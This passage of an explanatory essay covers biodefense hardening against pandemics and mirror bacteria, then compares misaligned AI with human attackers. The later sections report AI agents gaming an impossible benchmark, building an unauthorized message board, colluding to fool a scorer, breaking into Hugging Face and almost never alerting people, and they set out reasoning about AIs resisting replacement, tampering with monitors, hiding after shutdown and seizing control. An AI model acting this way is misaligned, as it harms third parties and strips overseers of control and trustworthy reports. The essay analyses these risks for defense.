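Trials are slow partly because researchers have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech's final analysis was based on 170 cases of Covid-19 among about 43,000 volunteers. AI might help researchers recruit people where the disease is spreading, but it can't make side effects appear sooner. Preparation can save some time. allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026) describes a plan to keep African trial sites "warm", with staff and equipment ready between outbreaks.

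*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will speed up work that relies on reasoning or simulation much more than work that needs slow experiments, such as drug development. Institutions can also cause delays. The US Food and Drug Administration held its advisory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its results, possibly because it has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

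Manufacturing also depends on physical supplies. The secretariat reports that vaccine makers in poorer countries wait a long time for ingredients such as enzymes and lipids. AI could help them plan production, but somebody still has to make the ingredients and fill and deliver the vials.

Political delays may be the hardest to shorten. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, but many Western governments waited until March to impose strict measures. If infections double every five days, a six-week delay multiplies them by about 340. AI could give leaders better forecasts, but it would not make them willing to act on those forecasts by closing businesses or borders.

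According to the secretariat, much of AI's value lies in work before an outbreak. Researchers could use it to design prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, then test their safety in people. This would leave less to do when a related virus appeared. The prototypes would shorten the response only for the virus families that researchers had chosen to study.

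## Protection that limits the damage of a successful attack

If an attack outruns every response, the damage depends on protection that people have already installed. Premise 8 is that this protection will not keep the damage from becoming catastrophic. Passive hardening is the kind of installed protection that works without anyone noticing or identifying the attack. A fire-resistant wall, for example, slows a fire whether an arsonist or a faulty heater started it.

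Unlike policing, hardening doesn't require knowing who will attack, when, or with what. It also succeeds if an attack that would have killed billions goes ahead but kills far fewer. Releasing a pathogen would then no longer be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a rogue would need more than one success.

### How much protection stops an epidemic

Suppose each case of a disease infects R₀ other people when nobody has immunity or protection. If protective measures cut transmission by a share *x*, each case infects

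R = R₀ × (1 − *x*)

The epidemic shrinks when R is below 1, which requires *x* to be greater than 1 − 1/R₀. If each case would otherwise infect three others, transmission has to fall by more than two-thirds. The same share of people would have to be immune for immunity alone to shrink the epidemic, but hardening can reduce transmission by that much without anyone falling ill first.

Measures that could not stop an outbreak alone can stop it together. For example, each case might infect three others without any protection. If one measure cuts transmission by 40 percent, another cuts it by 50 percent and their effects are independent, each case infects 3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.9 others. An outbreak that starts with 100 infections then ends after about 1,000 in total.

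Measures that fall short of the threshold still save lives. In a standard epidemic model, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−R*z*). The table applies this to a disease that kills one in five of the people it infects, assuming that nobody changes their behavior and no vaccine arrives:

| Protection in place | New infections per case | Eventually infected | Killed |
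|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 94% | 18.8% |
| 40 percent cut | 1.8 | 73% | 14.6% |
| 50 percent cut | 1.5 | 58% | 11.7% |
| Both | 0.9 | Almost nobody | Almost nobody |

Without protection, this disease would kill more than 15 percent of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold. Either measure alone would keep deaths below that level, though the result would still be horrific.

An attacker could choose a more contagious disease. If each case would infect 12 others, as measles can, transmission would have to fall by 92 percent to stop the outbreak from growing. The same two measures would leave 3.6 new infections per case. Defenders would need four independent measures that each halved transmission.

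### Few ways into the body

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out a plan for limiting the damage of a successful biological attack in *The Four Pillars* in 2025. He thinks preparing a separate remedy for each dangerous pathogen will fail against a determined attacker, because nobody can list every possibility. But any pathogen has to enter a body to harm it, and there are only a few ways in. Rich countries already prevent most waterborne disease, but he considers the lungs the hardest to protect because people cannot stop breathing for long.

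His plan has four layers:

- Personal protective equipment, mainly respirators.
- "Biohardening", which means making buildings resistant to pathogens through physical barriers, filters and sterilization.
- Detection that works for any pathogen.
- Medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, developed after the attack.

The equipment and buildings are meant to keep people alive and essential industries running until the medical countermeasures are ready. Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three layers might be able to provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. 80,000 Hours reports that his team expects the plan to reduce the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half, but this estimate comes from people who are promoting the plan.

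*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion about the physical measures. It examined a fast pandemic, a silent one and one in which the pathogen also persists in the environment, and found physical defenses plausible in all three. But it assumed a near-worst-case pathogen and a near-best-case response, in which officials act swiftly and most people comply. The result therefore suggests that the defenses could work, not that people would use them well. The study is also not fully independent support for Snyder-Beattie's plan, because Open Philanthropy helped fund it and two researchers whose work he relied on gave RAND feedback.

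### Respirators and cleaner air

Snyder-Beattie favors elastomeric respirators, which have a reusable rubbery facepiece and replaceable filters. By his figures, they typically cost $20 to $80, last more than ten years in storage and work for six months without new filters. Most have a protection factor above 100, meaning the wearer breathes in less than 1 percent of the particles in the surrounding air. A disposable N95 mask costs a dollar or less but has a factor of only 10 to 100. A hazmat suit with its own air supply has a factor of about a million but costs thousands of dollars.

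He cites estimates that protecting 12 to 45 million workers would probably prevent the collapse of essential services in the United States. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. His target of 30 million for less than $500 million requires a price below $17 each. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5, but buyers would have to check that they work.

Respirators protect best when they also filter exhaled air. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear respirators that cut particles by a factor of 100 in each direction, the healthy person's exposure falls by a factor of 10,000. Patel and colleagues recommend respirators with filtered exhalation for all vital workers, and air cleaning in their workplaces equivalent to 2.5 air changes an hour. In a well-mixed room that already gets one air change an hour, the added cleaning would reduce the concentration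 of airborne particles by 71 percent.

They set these requirements with the Wells-Riley model, in which the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−dose). One unit of dose is the amount that infects 63 percent of people. Suppose a worker without protection would inhale ten units per shift, a figure invented for illustration:

| Protection | Infected after one shift | Infected after 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|
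| None | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| The worker wears a respirator | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Everyone wears one | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Everyone wears one and the air is cleaner | 0.03% | 2.8% |

Protection that looks good for a day can therefore fail over several months. Small lapses also matter. A worker who takes off a factor-100 respirator for five minutes of an eight-hour shift in contaminated air roughly doubles their exposure. Snyder-Beattie expects people to wear respirators properly if infection means certain death, but they may be less careful if the disease seems mild at first.

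Stockpiled respirators only help if somebody notices the attack and tells people to put them on. Snyder-Beattie therefore wants to detect an attack at least a month before most of the world would be infected. If infections doubled every three days, that would mean detecting it when about 0.1 percent of people had caught the disease. Air cleaners that run every day would offer some protection even against a pandemic that nobody had noticed.

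Germicidal ultraviolet light could do the same by killing or disabling microbes in the air. During a measles epidemic in 1941, the engineer William Wells and his colleagues compared classrooms near Philadelphia with and without ultraviolet lamps. About 13 percent of susceptible pupils caught measles in the rooms with lamps, compared with 54 percent in the rooms without them. Later trials in rural New York found little benefit, possibly because pupils infected each other on crowded school buses, where lamps in the school could not protect them.

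Conventional germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so installers usually aim them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength that hardly penetrates the outer layer of skin, so lamps could shine on an occupied room. In a 2022 experiment, Ewan Eadie and colleagues used it to reduce airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98 percent. The experiment didn't measure illness, so it doesn't show how much far-UVC would slow an epidemic. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms that use them need ventilation.

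Snyder-Beattie also wants researchers to test cheaper emergency measures. One is a vapor of triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that seems to kill airborne pathogens and to be safe to breathe. Another is a guide that would help ordinary people use household or stockpiled materials to retrofit a building within two weeks, reducing environmental pathogens by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He calls this do-it-yourself approach speculative.

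### Food and power

People who run out of food have to leave home, however contagious the disease. World grain stocks usually equal about 110 days of consumption, and China holds around half of them. Several countries, including Finland and Switzerland, also require emergency food reserves. These stocks and reserves would give farms and transport time to recover, but if production stopped completely, they would run out long before a vaccine reached everyone.

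Electricity is harder to store on that scale, so hardening the power system means keeping backup generators for water plants and hospitals, fuel to run them, and spare parts for the grid. Large transformers can take years to replace, so a spare is worth much more after an attack than it cost. These reserves would help whether a pandemic, a cyberattack or a storm caused the shortage.

### Software that gives attackers fewer openings

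Hardening software means removing whole classes of flaws before someone exploits them. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, prevent a program from accidentally reading or changing memory it should not touch. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70 percent of serious vulnerabilities in major products to such memory errors. After Google began writing more new Android code in memory-safe languages, these errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, even though much of the old code remained.

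Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009, researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. At the same rate, verifying 35 million lines, about the size of the Linux kernel, would take about 80,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work, but a proof covers only what the specification describes. It would not stop an attacker who tricked an employee into handing over a password.

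Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that engineers have known most of the techniques needed to build secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, which gives each program only the specific permissions it needs. The main obstacle is that companies have built a multitrillion-dollar computer industry on insecure foundations and will not start over. The paper suggests growing secure systems inside the existing ones until they can replace them, much as cities require owners who renovate buildings to reinforce them against earthquakes. Android's experience suggests that gradual replacement can work.

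They consider the American power grid the most urgent place to start, because repairing it after a cyberattack could take months or even years. They expect a major attack to increase spending on familiar methods that do not work, since untested alternatives look risky in an emergency. If they are right, defenders cannot count on a smaller attack to prompt the necessary changes.

Peterson and colleagues also imagine an "active shield" against advanced nanotechnology, a decentralized network that would detect and stop attacks while its parts monitored one another. Unlike passive hardening, it would have to recognize an attack. They want secure computers in place first, because an attacker who took over the network could use it against the people it was meant to protect.

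### What hardening leaves exposed

An attacker can look for a target that nobody has hardened. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, Snyder-Beattie estimates that attacks on humans account for more than 95 percent of biological risk and attacks on agriculture for less than 5 percent. At 95 percent, a 90 percent reduction in the risk from attacks on humans would cut total biological risk by about 85 percent if the other risks stayed the same. But his estimate is for a world where people are poorly protected. If protecting people worked, some attackers might target crops instead. The benefit would then be smaller, and defenders would need food reserves more than respirators.

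Barnett and Scher doubt that defenders can block every offensive technology. This is a strong objection to developing a separate vaccine for every threat, but a weaker objection to using filters and respirators, which work on many kinds of particles. Even so, making one weapon may be easier than equipping a billion people.

Unequal coverage is a bigger problem. Suppose half of a population wears nearly perfect respirators and everyone mixes freely. If each case would otherwise infect three people, an infected person without a respirator still infects 1.5 others, so the epidemic continues among the unprotected half.

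The same can happen between countries. If a country has reduced new infections to 0.9 per case, each imported case leads to a chain of about ten infections on average, including the imported one, before the chain dies out. A country can therefore protect itself while its neighbors remain exposed, so hardening isn't purely a weakest-link defense. But if the richest billion people had full protection and the other seven billion had none, the disease in the table would still kill about 1.3 billion people, which is above Bostrom's threshold.

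Protection also decays if nobody maintains it. In 2006, California began building an emergency stockpile that included mobile hospitals and about 50 million N95 masks. It cut the funding in 2011, after a financial crisis, and had to search for masks when Covid-19 arrived. Voters can easily mistake an unused stockpile for a waste of money. Cleaner air may be easier to defend in a budget because it also reduces everyday illness.

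### Mirror bacteria

Some threats, such as mirror bacteria, could defeat most of this protection. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made them, and they could not evolve from existing life.

In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, warning against creating mirror organisms. Several of the scientists had previously considered this a worthwhile scientific goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They changed their minds after studying the risks.

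Immune systems recognize invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not control them either. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that most existing antibiotics would not work, since they also depend on molecular shape. Researchers could probably develop new drugs and vaccines, but protecting every affected species would likely be impossible.

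Scientists inferred these dangers from experiments on ordinary organisms and mirror-image molecules. Mirror bacteria would have less usable food, and nobody knows whether they would spread as widely as critics fear. The Straits Times points out that researchers could not settle some of these questions without creating the organisms.

If the fears are correct, people would catch the disease from their surroundings, so the two-thirds threshold would no longer apply and isolating patients would not end the danger. Respirators would protect their wearers but could not block the disease at its source. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that a protection factor of 100 would be enough for people working outdoors. He suggests stockpiling some respirators with higher factors and notes that some military gas masks exceed 10,000.

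People would also need clean places to eat and sleep. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their populations, but these would hold only about 0.2 percent of humanity, and only until the food ran out. For this scenario, Patel and colleagues looked at fully enclosed suits and shelters that pump in filtered air to keep contaminated air out. They recommend building prototypes and answering basic questions about performance, so this protection is far from ready. None of these suits or shelters would save crops growing in open fields.

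For these reasons, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) puts prevention first and treats resilience as a limited fallback. It calls for action before anyone makes the first mirror organism, because containment might be impossible afterward. It also recommends that the United States work with China and commit not to develop mirror life, even if the United States suspects that someone else is trying to.

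There is still no binding worldwide ban on creating mirror organisms. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for their creation. The policy does not ban privately funded work, which would require further legislation. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a global moratorium, and *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposes an international forum to agree on limits. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders to prepare for stronger government action.

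Scientists also disagree about how early the research should stop. Mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce may make useful drugs, but the techniques for making them could also bring scientists closer to creating mirror organisms. The UK Government's *Mirror life* therefore stresses the difference between individual molecules and anything that can copy itself.

A single rogue actor cannot yet make mirror bacteria, because doing so would require large investments and major scientific advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026) says it might become possible in ten to 30 years. If researchers made the process routine, a small group might eventually repeat it. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* argues that it is hard to see how anyone could then stop a sufficiently motivated attacker. Protection therefore depends mainly on preventing anyone from developing the capability,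 which challenges premise 1 rather than premise 8.

### Whether protection can be ready in time

Some of this protection could be ready within a few years. Factories already make elastomeric respirators, so a government mainly has to order them, store them near essential workers and replace them when they expire. Even if Esvelt is right that the knowledge needed to cause a pandemic will spread widely by 2032, countries that start soon could probably equip those workers before then.

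Buildings and software take longer. If owners improve ventilation only when they renovate, and renovate 3 percent of buildings a year, covering two-thirds of them would take 36 years. At 10 percent a year, it would take a little over ten. Portable air cleaners avoid this delay because they need no renovation.

AI could shorten the time available to build protections by speeding up dangerous research more than construction or politics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to a century of normal technological change in which people are awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. AI could also help design better filters and find software flaws, but making the filters and installing the software fixes would still take time, as making vaccines does.

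A rich majority of defenders has an advantage because it can buy protection before it knows who will attack. If about 12 percent of the world's people do essential work, equipping them all with $50 respirators would cost roughly $50 billion, less than 2 percent of the world's military spending in 2024. A rogue who doubled their budget would not make the respirators less effective, though they might use the money to find another way to attack.

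However, the majority has to agree to spend the money, and rich countries would have to pay for many people outside their borders. They would also have to pay before an emergency. In early 2020, governments that had waited competed for the same masks, and several restricted exports.

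## Misaligned AI compared with people who use AI as the attacker

A respirator protects its wearer whether a person or an AI released the pathogen, but most other defenses work better against one kind of rogue than the other. For example, police can arrest a terrorist, and a developer can switch off an AI. The premises of the single-rogue objection may therefore hold for a person who uses AI and fail for a misaligned AI, or the reverse.

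### How the two kinds of rogue differ

Nobody has yet seen an AI attempt a catastrophe, so the right-hand column of this table is informed guesswork:

| | Person or small group using AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Often destruction, sometimes power or money | Probably control, since power and resources help with almost any goal |
| Number | Very few, mostly acting separately | Possibly thousands of copies with the same goals |
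| Ability compared with the defenders' AI | Usually weaker, since developers restrict their best models | Possibly equal, since it may be the defenders' best model |
| Patience | Limited by money, age and fear of arrest | Possibly years, unless its developer replaces it |
| Need for helpers | Skilled accomplices, or an AI that can do their work | People for physical tasks, until robots can do them |
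| Ability to copy itself | None | High, if it can reach enough computers |
| Exposure to shutdown | Arrest or death usually ends the plot | High on its developer's computers, low once it has copies elsewhere |

People rarely satisfy premise 4, because few are both willing and able to cause a catastrophe. A misaligned AI might be both from the start, since the training that made it capable could also have given it the wrong goals. It is less clear whether a misaligned AI would satisfy premise 6. It has no relatives to confide in, but its developer can record everything it does on the company's computers, whereas police can't monitor a human suspect that completely.

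The difference in number matters most for the argument that a majority of defenders can prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, about ten agents will be misaligned and about 990 can oppose them. If all 1,000 are copies of one model and share its flaws, there is a 99 percent chance that none is misaligned and a 1 percent chance that all of them are. The average number of misaligned agents is ten in both cases, but with identical copies there may be no aligned agents left to act as defenders.

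Defenders can also lose their advantage in ability when the attacker is a misaligned AI. They will usually have better models than a terrorist who downloaded one, but if the rogue AI is the best model in the world, their strongest tool may be another copy of it.

A rogue can also combine features of both kinds of attacker. In 2023 an anonymous user told ChaosGPT, an agent built on a commercial language model, to destroy humanity. It did little more than search the web and post on Twitter. A far more capable agent with the same instructions would have a terrorist's goal and an AI's ability to copy itself, and it might not care about its own survival.

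### An AI that kills everyone loses its workforce

An AI that cares about its survival has a strong reason not to kill everyone. It runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. People operate the power plants, repair the cables, mine the metals and run the chip factories. If they all died, most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks, and the AI would soon stop running.

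This restraint would end once machines could do all that work. Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, proposes this milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* and defines it as an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks it could plausibly arrive within five to ten years. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’* summarizes how she expects it to happen. In the early 2030s, AI becomes better than the best human experts at any task that can be done remotely on a computer, then uses human workers to build robots. Within another year or two, AIs could run chip factories, make repairs and gather raw materials without human labor.

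Cotra debated the forecast with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* She thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, and he called that "pretty unlikely". An automated summary, PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, reports that Lee suggested a timeline of 50 years or longer and cited slow progress in robotics and self-driving cars.

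Cotra replies to such comparisons that robotics now benefits from the same large models and learning methods that improved chatbots. That may speed up robot development, but a self-sufficient AI would need every essential industry to work without people. The weakest-link rule, which usually favors the rogue, therefore works against it here. If machines could do everything except make one chemical that chip factories need, the AI would still depend on the people who make that chemical.

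However, an AI might not have to wait until every industry is automated. If 5 percent of its working chips failed each year, about 60 percent would still work after ten years, and that might be enough time to automate the remaining industries. Power would be a more urgent problem, though solar panels and batteries could supply a small data center for years with little repair.

The restraint also may not protect everyone. In the debate, Cotra suggested forecasting weaker milestones, such as how many people a given population of AIs would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could follow the AI's directions. If ten million workers were enough, the AI would have a practical reason to keep alive those workers and the people who feed them, but not all eight billion of us. It would need a way to kill selectively, because a pandemic would endanger the workers too unless the AI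 could protect them in advance.

An AI's dependence on people is therefore a good reason to doubt that it would cause extinction soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would cause devastation that meets Bostrom's threshold. The argument does not apply to an AI that does not plan ahead, such as one whose only goal is to finish today's task, because that goal does not require electricity next year.

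### Ruling takes more than one success

A group that releases a pathogen capable of killing billions has nothing more to do, but an AI that wants to rule has to gain resources without alarming anyone, overcome the people who resist, and then stay in power. The claim that a rogue needs to succeed only once therefore fits people who want destruction much better than an AI that wants control.

The extra time gives defenders more chances to discover a plot. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of doing so each year. A group that needs one year to prepare an attack has an 80 percent chance of escaping notice, while an AI that needs ten years to take control has an 11 percent chance. If discovery leads to a successful shutdown, the defenders, rather than the attacker, need to succeed only once. A majority's wealth is also more useful in a long contest over resources, the kind Christiano's strategy-stealing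 assumption describes.

But an AI may become harder to detect as it gains power, for example by tampering with the systems that monitor it. If the yearly chance of discovery starts at 20 percent and halves every year, the AI has a 65 percent chance of remaining hidden for ten years. Almost all the risk of discovery comes in the first three years, so defenders should concentrate on catching it early.

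### Threats, early attacks and hiding

An AI could threaten to kill everyone even if doing so would also destroy it, though people might then doubt the threat. They would have more reason to believe it if they were about to delete the AI anyway, or if the AI threatened one city instead of the whole world. But defenders who receive a threat learn that they have an enemy, so making one is a poor choice for an AI that they can switch off within minutes and a better choice for an AI with copies in many countries.

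Other AIs may attack before they are ready. Salib and Goldstein argue that a misaligned AI has reason to expect its developer to replace it, which gives it a deadline. If an attack now would succeed with probability *p*₀, and an attack next year with probability *p*₁, waiting is better only if the AI's chance of still running next year is higher than

*p*₀ ÷ *p*₁

Suppose an AI's attack has a 5 percent chance of success now and would have a 40 percent chance next year. The AI does better to wait if it has more than a 12.5 percent chance of lasting until then. If its chance is lower, it does better to attack now, even though it will probably fail.

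Early attacks by weak AIs are better for defenders than late attacks by strong ones, and a failed attack is a warning. Early attacks are still dangerous if they happen often, because a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. An AI may also see no need to act before it is replaced if it expects its successor to have the same goals and be able to finish the work.

An AI could also hide and wait. One player in a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., has published an account in which this happened. The exercise was based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. When an AI openly went rogue, the players shut AI down around the world and unplugged the servers. Doing this properly took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. At the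 end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because the hidden AI would probably outmaneuver everyone else.

The result depended on the players' own judgment, so it shows what informed people find plausible rather than what would happen. An AI on a few computers could run only a few copies of itself, and after a worldwide shutdown it would have trouble finding more hardware without attracting attention. It would still need people to keep the power on.

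In the account, the players had also switched off the AIs that might have competed with the rogue. A worldwide shutdown removes most of the danger, but it also removes the AIs from the defender majority. Leaving those AIs running would have helped only if they were trustworthy and people let them act fast enough.

### Seven hundred agents that attacked together

The single-rogue problem assumes a lone attacker. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another jointly attacked Hugging Face. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

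OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw, which they had not intended. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 eventually used the same unauthorized message board.

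The agents soon found a way to work out the answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they organized large projects to fool the scorer. OpenAI had never switched that check on. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked.

OpenAI reports that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the agents did not need a huge lead over everyone else's AI to break into a well-defended company.

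People at both companies noticed parts of what was happening, but it took them weeks to put the parts together:

- Late May: a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- June 27: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
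- July 4 and 5: the agents' activity made a shared system crash. Staff found that someone had taken control of it, and they took it offline.
- July 7: OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after making repairs.
- July 8: agents created the main message board on the rebuilt system.
- July 11 to 13: agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on July 13.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
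- July 19: another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents again.
- July 20: OpenAI found evidence that they had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI took 23 days to get from the June alert to the discovery of July 20, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. The software developer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

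OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the importance of the message board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The case resembles Aum Shinrikyo's in that different people held the clues and nobody combined them in time.

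Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could shut the models down, an option no government has against a terrorist movement. By July 23 it had shut down almost everything that ran on that family of research models, and it shut down one remaining version on July 29. It also cut off its own researchers' access to the models.

### Whether any agent objected

Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

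Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but they do not give the total number of refusals. Another agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the message board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. The agent that vetoed this as manipulation was one of the most important attackers.

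No agent tried to alert a person. A search of all the records found that only three to six agents, less than half a percent, considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few instead raised their concerns with other agents on the message board.

Human conspiracies of this size usually leak. Even Aum had a defector who informed the police. If each of the 700 agents had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so would be less than one in 1,000. But the agents were not independent, since nearly all were copies of one model and were reading the same messages, so adding more copies might not have produced an informer.

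Agents sometimes put the group ahead of their own tasks. Some asked others to run experiments that could end those agents' runs and make them fail their tasks, and several agreed because the results would help the rest of the group. Agents near the end of their runs also passed their notes to others. This behavior weakens two of the restraints on a misaligned AI. The need to survive may not hold back an agent that is willing to end its own run, and an agent that can hand over its work has less reason to avoid replacement.

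### What the incident says about outnumbering a rogue

People who expect a majority of good AIs to stop a bad one are relying on that majority not to switch sides. At Hugging Face, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. If most AIs can switch sides within hours, the number of good ones beforehand is a poor predictor of who will win.

But the incident gives no reliable estimate of how often AI guards would join a rogue. Those 533 agents had already chosen to use an unauthorized channel, many had impossible tasks that gave them a reason to cheat, and nobody had asked them to guard anything. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and even if the total was only 20,000, 3.5 percent of them attacked. Most of the others may never have seen the message board, so their absence from the attack does not show that they would have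 refused to join.

It does give a reason to avoid relying on copies of one model. Agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests also found and used what an earlier agent had left for them. Two AIs from different developers might still cooperate, but they are less likely to share exactly the same flaw.

Even the investigation depended on one of the models involved, because the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not be sure they would have noticed.

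The investigation was also limited to a short period, mostly July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say the removals did not affect their conclusions except where noted. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could not run experiments on the main model or investigate whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. One worried that OpenAI's decision to lock the model away might teach future AIs not to get caught.

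The defenders contained this attack. Hugging Face cut the agents off without knowing whose they were, and it could repair the damage. However, most of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had suddenly stopped running more than a day earlier, for reasons the researchers could not determine. The attack might have been harder to stop if those agents had kept running.

None of the agents was attempting a catastrophe. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents often tried to evade automated security checks but made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. It later found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests. OpenAI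 made this measurement itself, and it does not cover an AI that has escaped those controls.

Despite these limits, Cotra was very alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing only for herself, she compared the incident with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, and felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months, leading AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of AI development. Governments and armed forces might depend on those models by then.

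One commenter replied that most ways of taking over the world would not be available within six months. But Cotra's forecast for that period covers only the hidden operation, and the later steps would need more capable models and much more trust from people. Her figure of 50 percent reflects how large the change felt to her after reading the evidence closely. How much of the whole path the agents covered can't be measured, because nobody knows how long it is.

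Her concern about secrecy is easier to assess. The agents in July left a huge written record because they were trying to fool a scorer. They could have hidden much more if they had been trying to fool people, so future defenders may not get such a clear record. Some of the agents that considered reporting the attack saw no way to do it. Developers could at least give every agent a simple way to alert a person, although this would not help with an agent that thinks reporting is somebody else's job.
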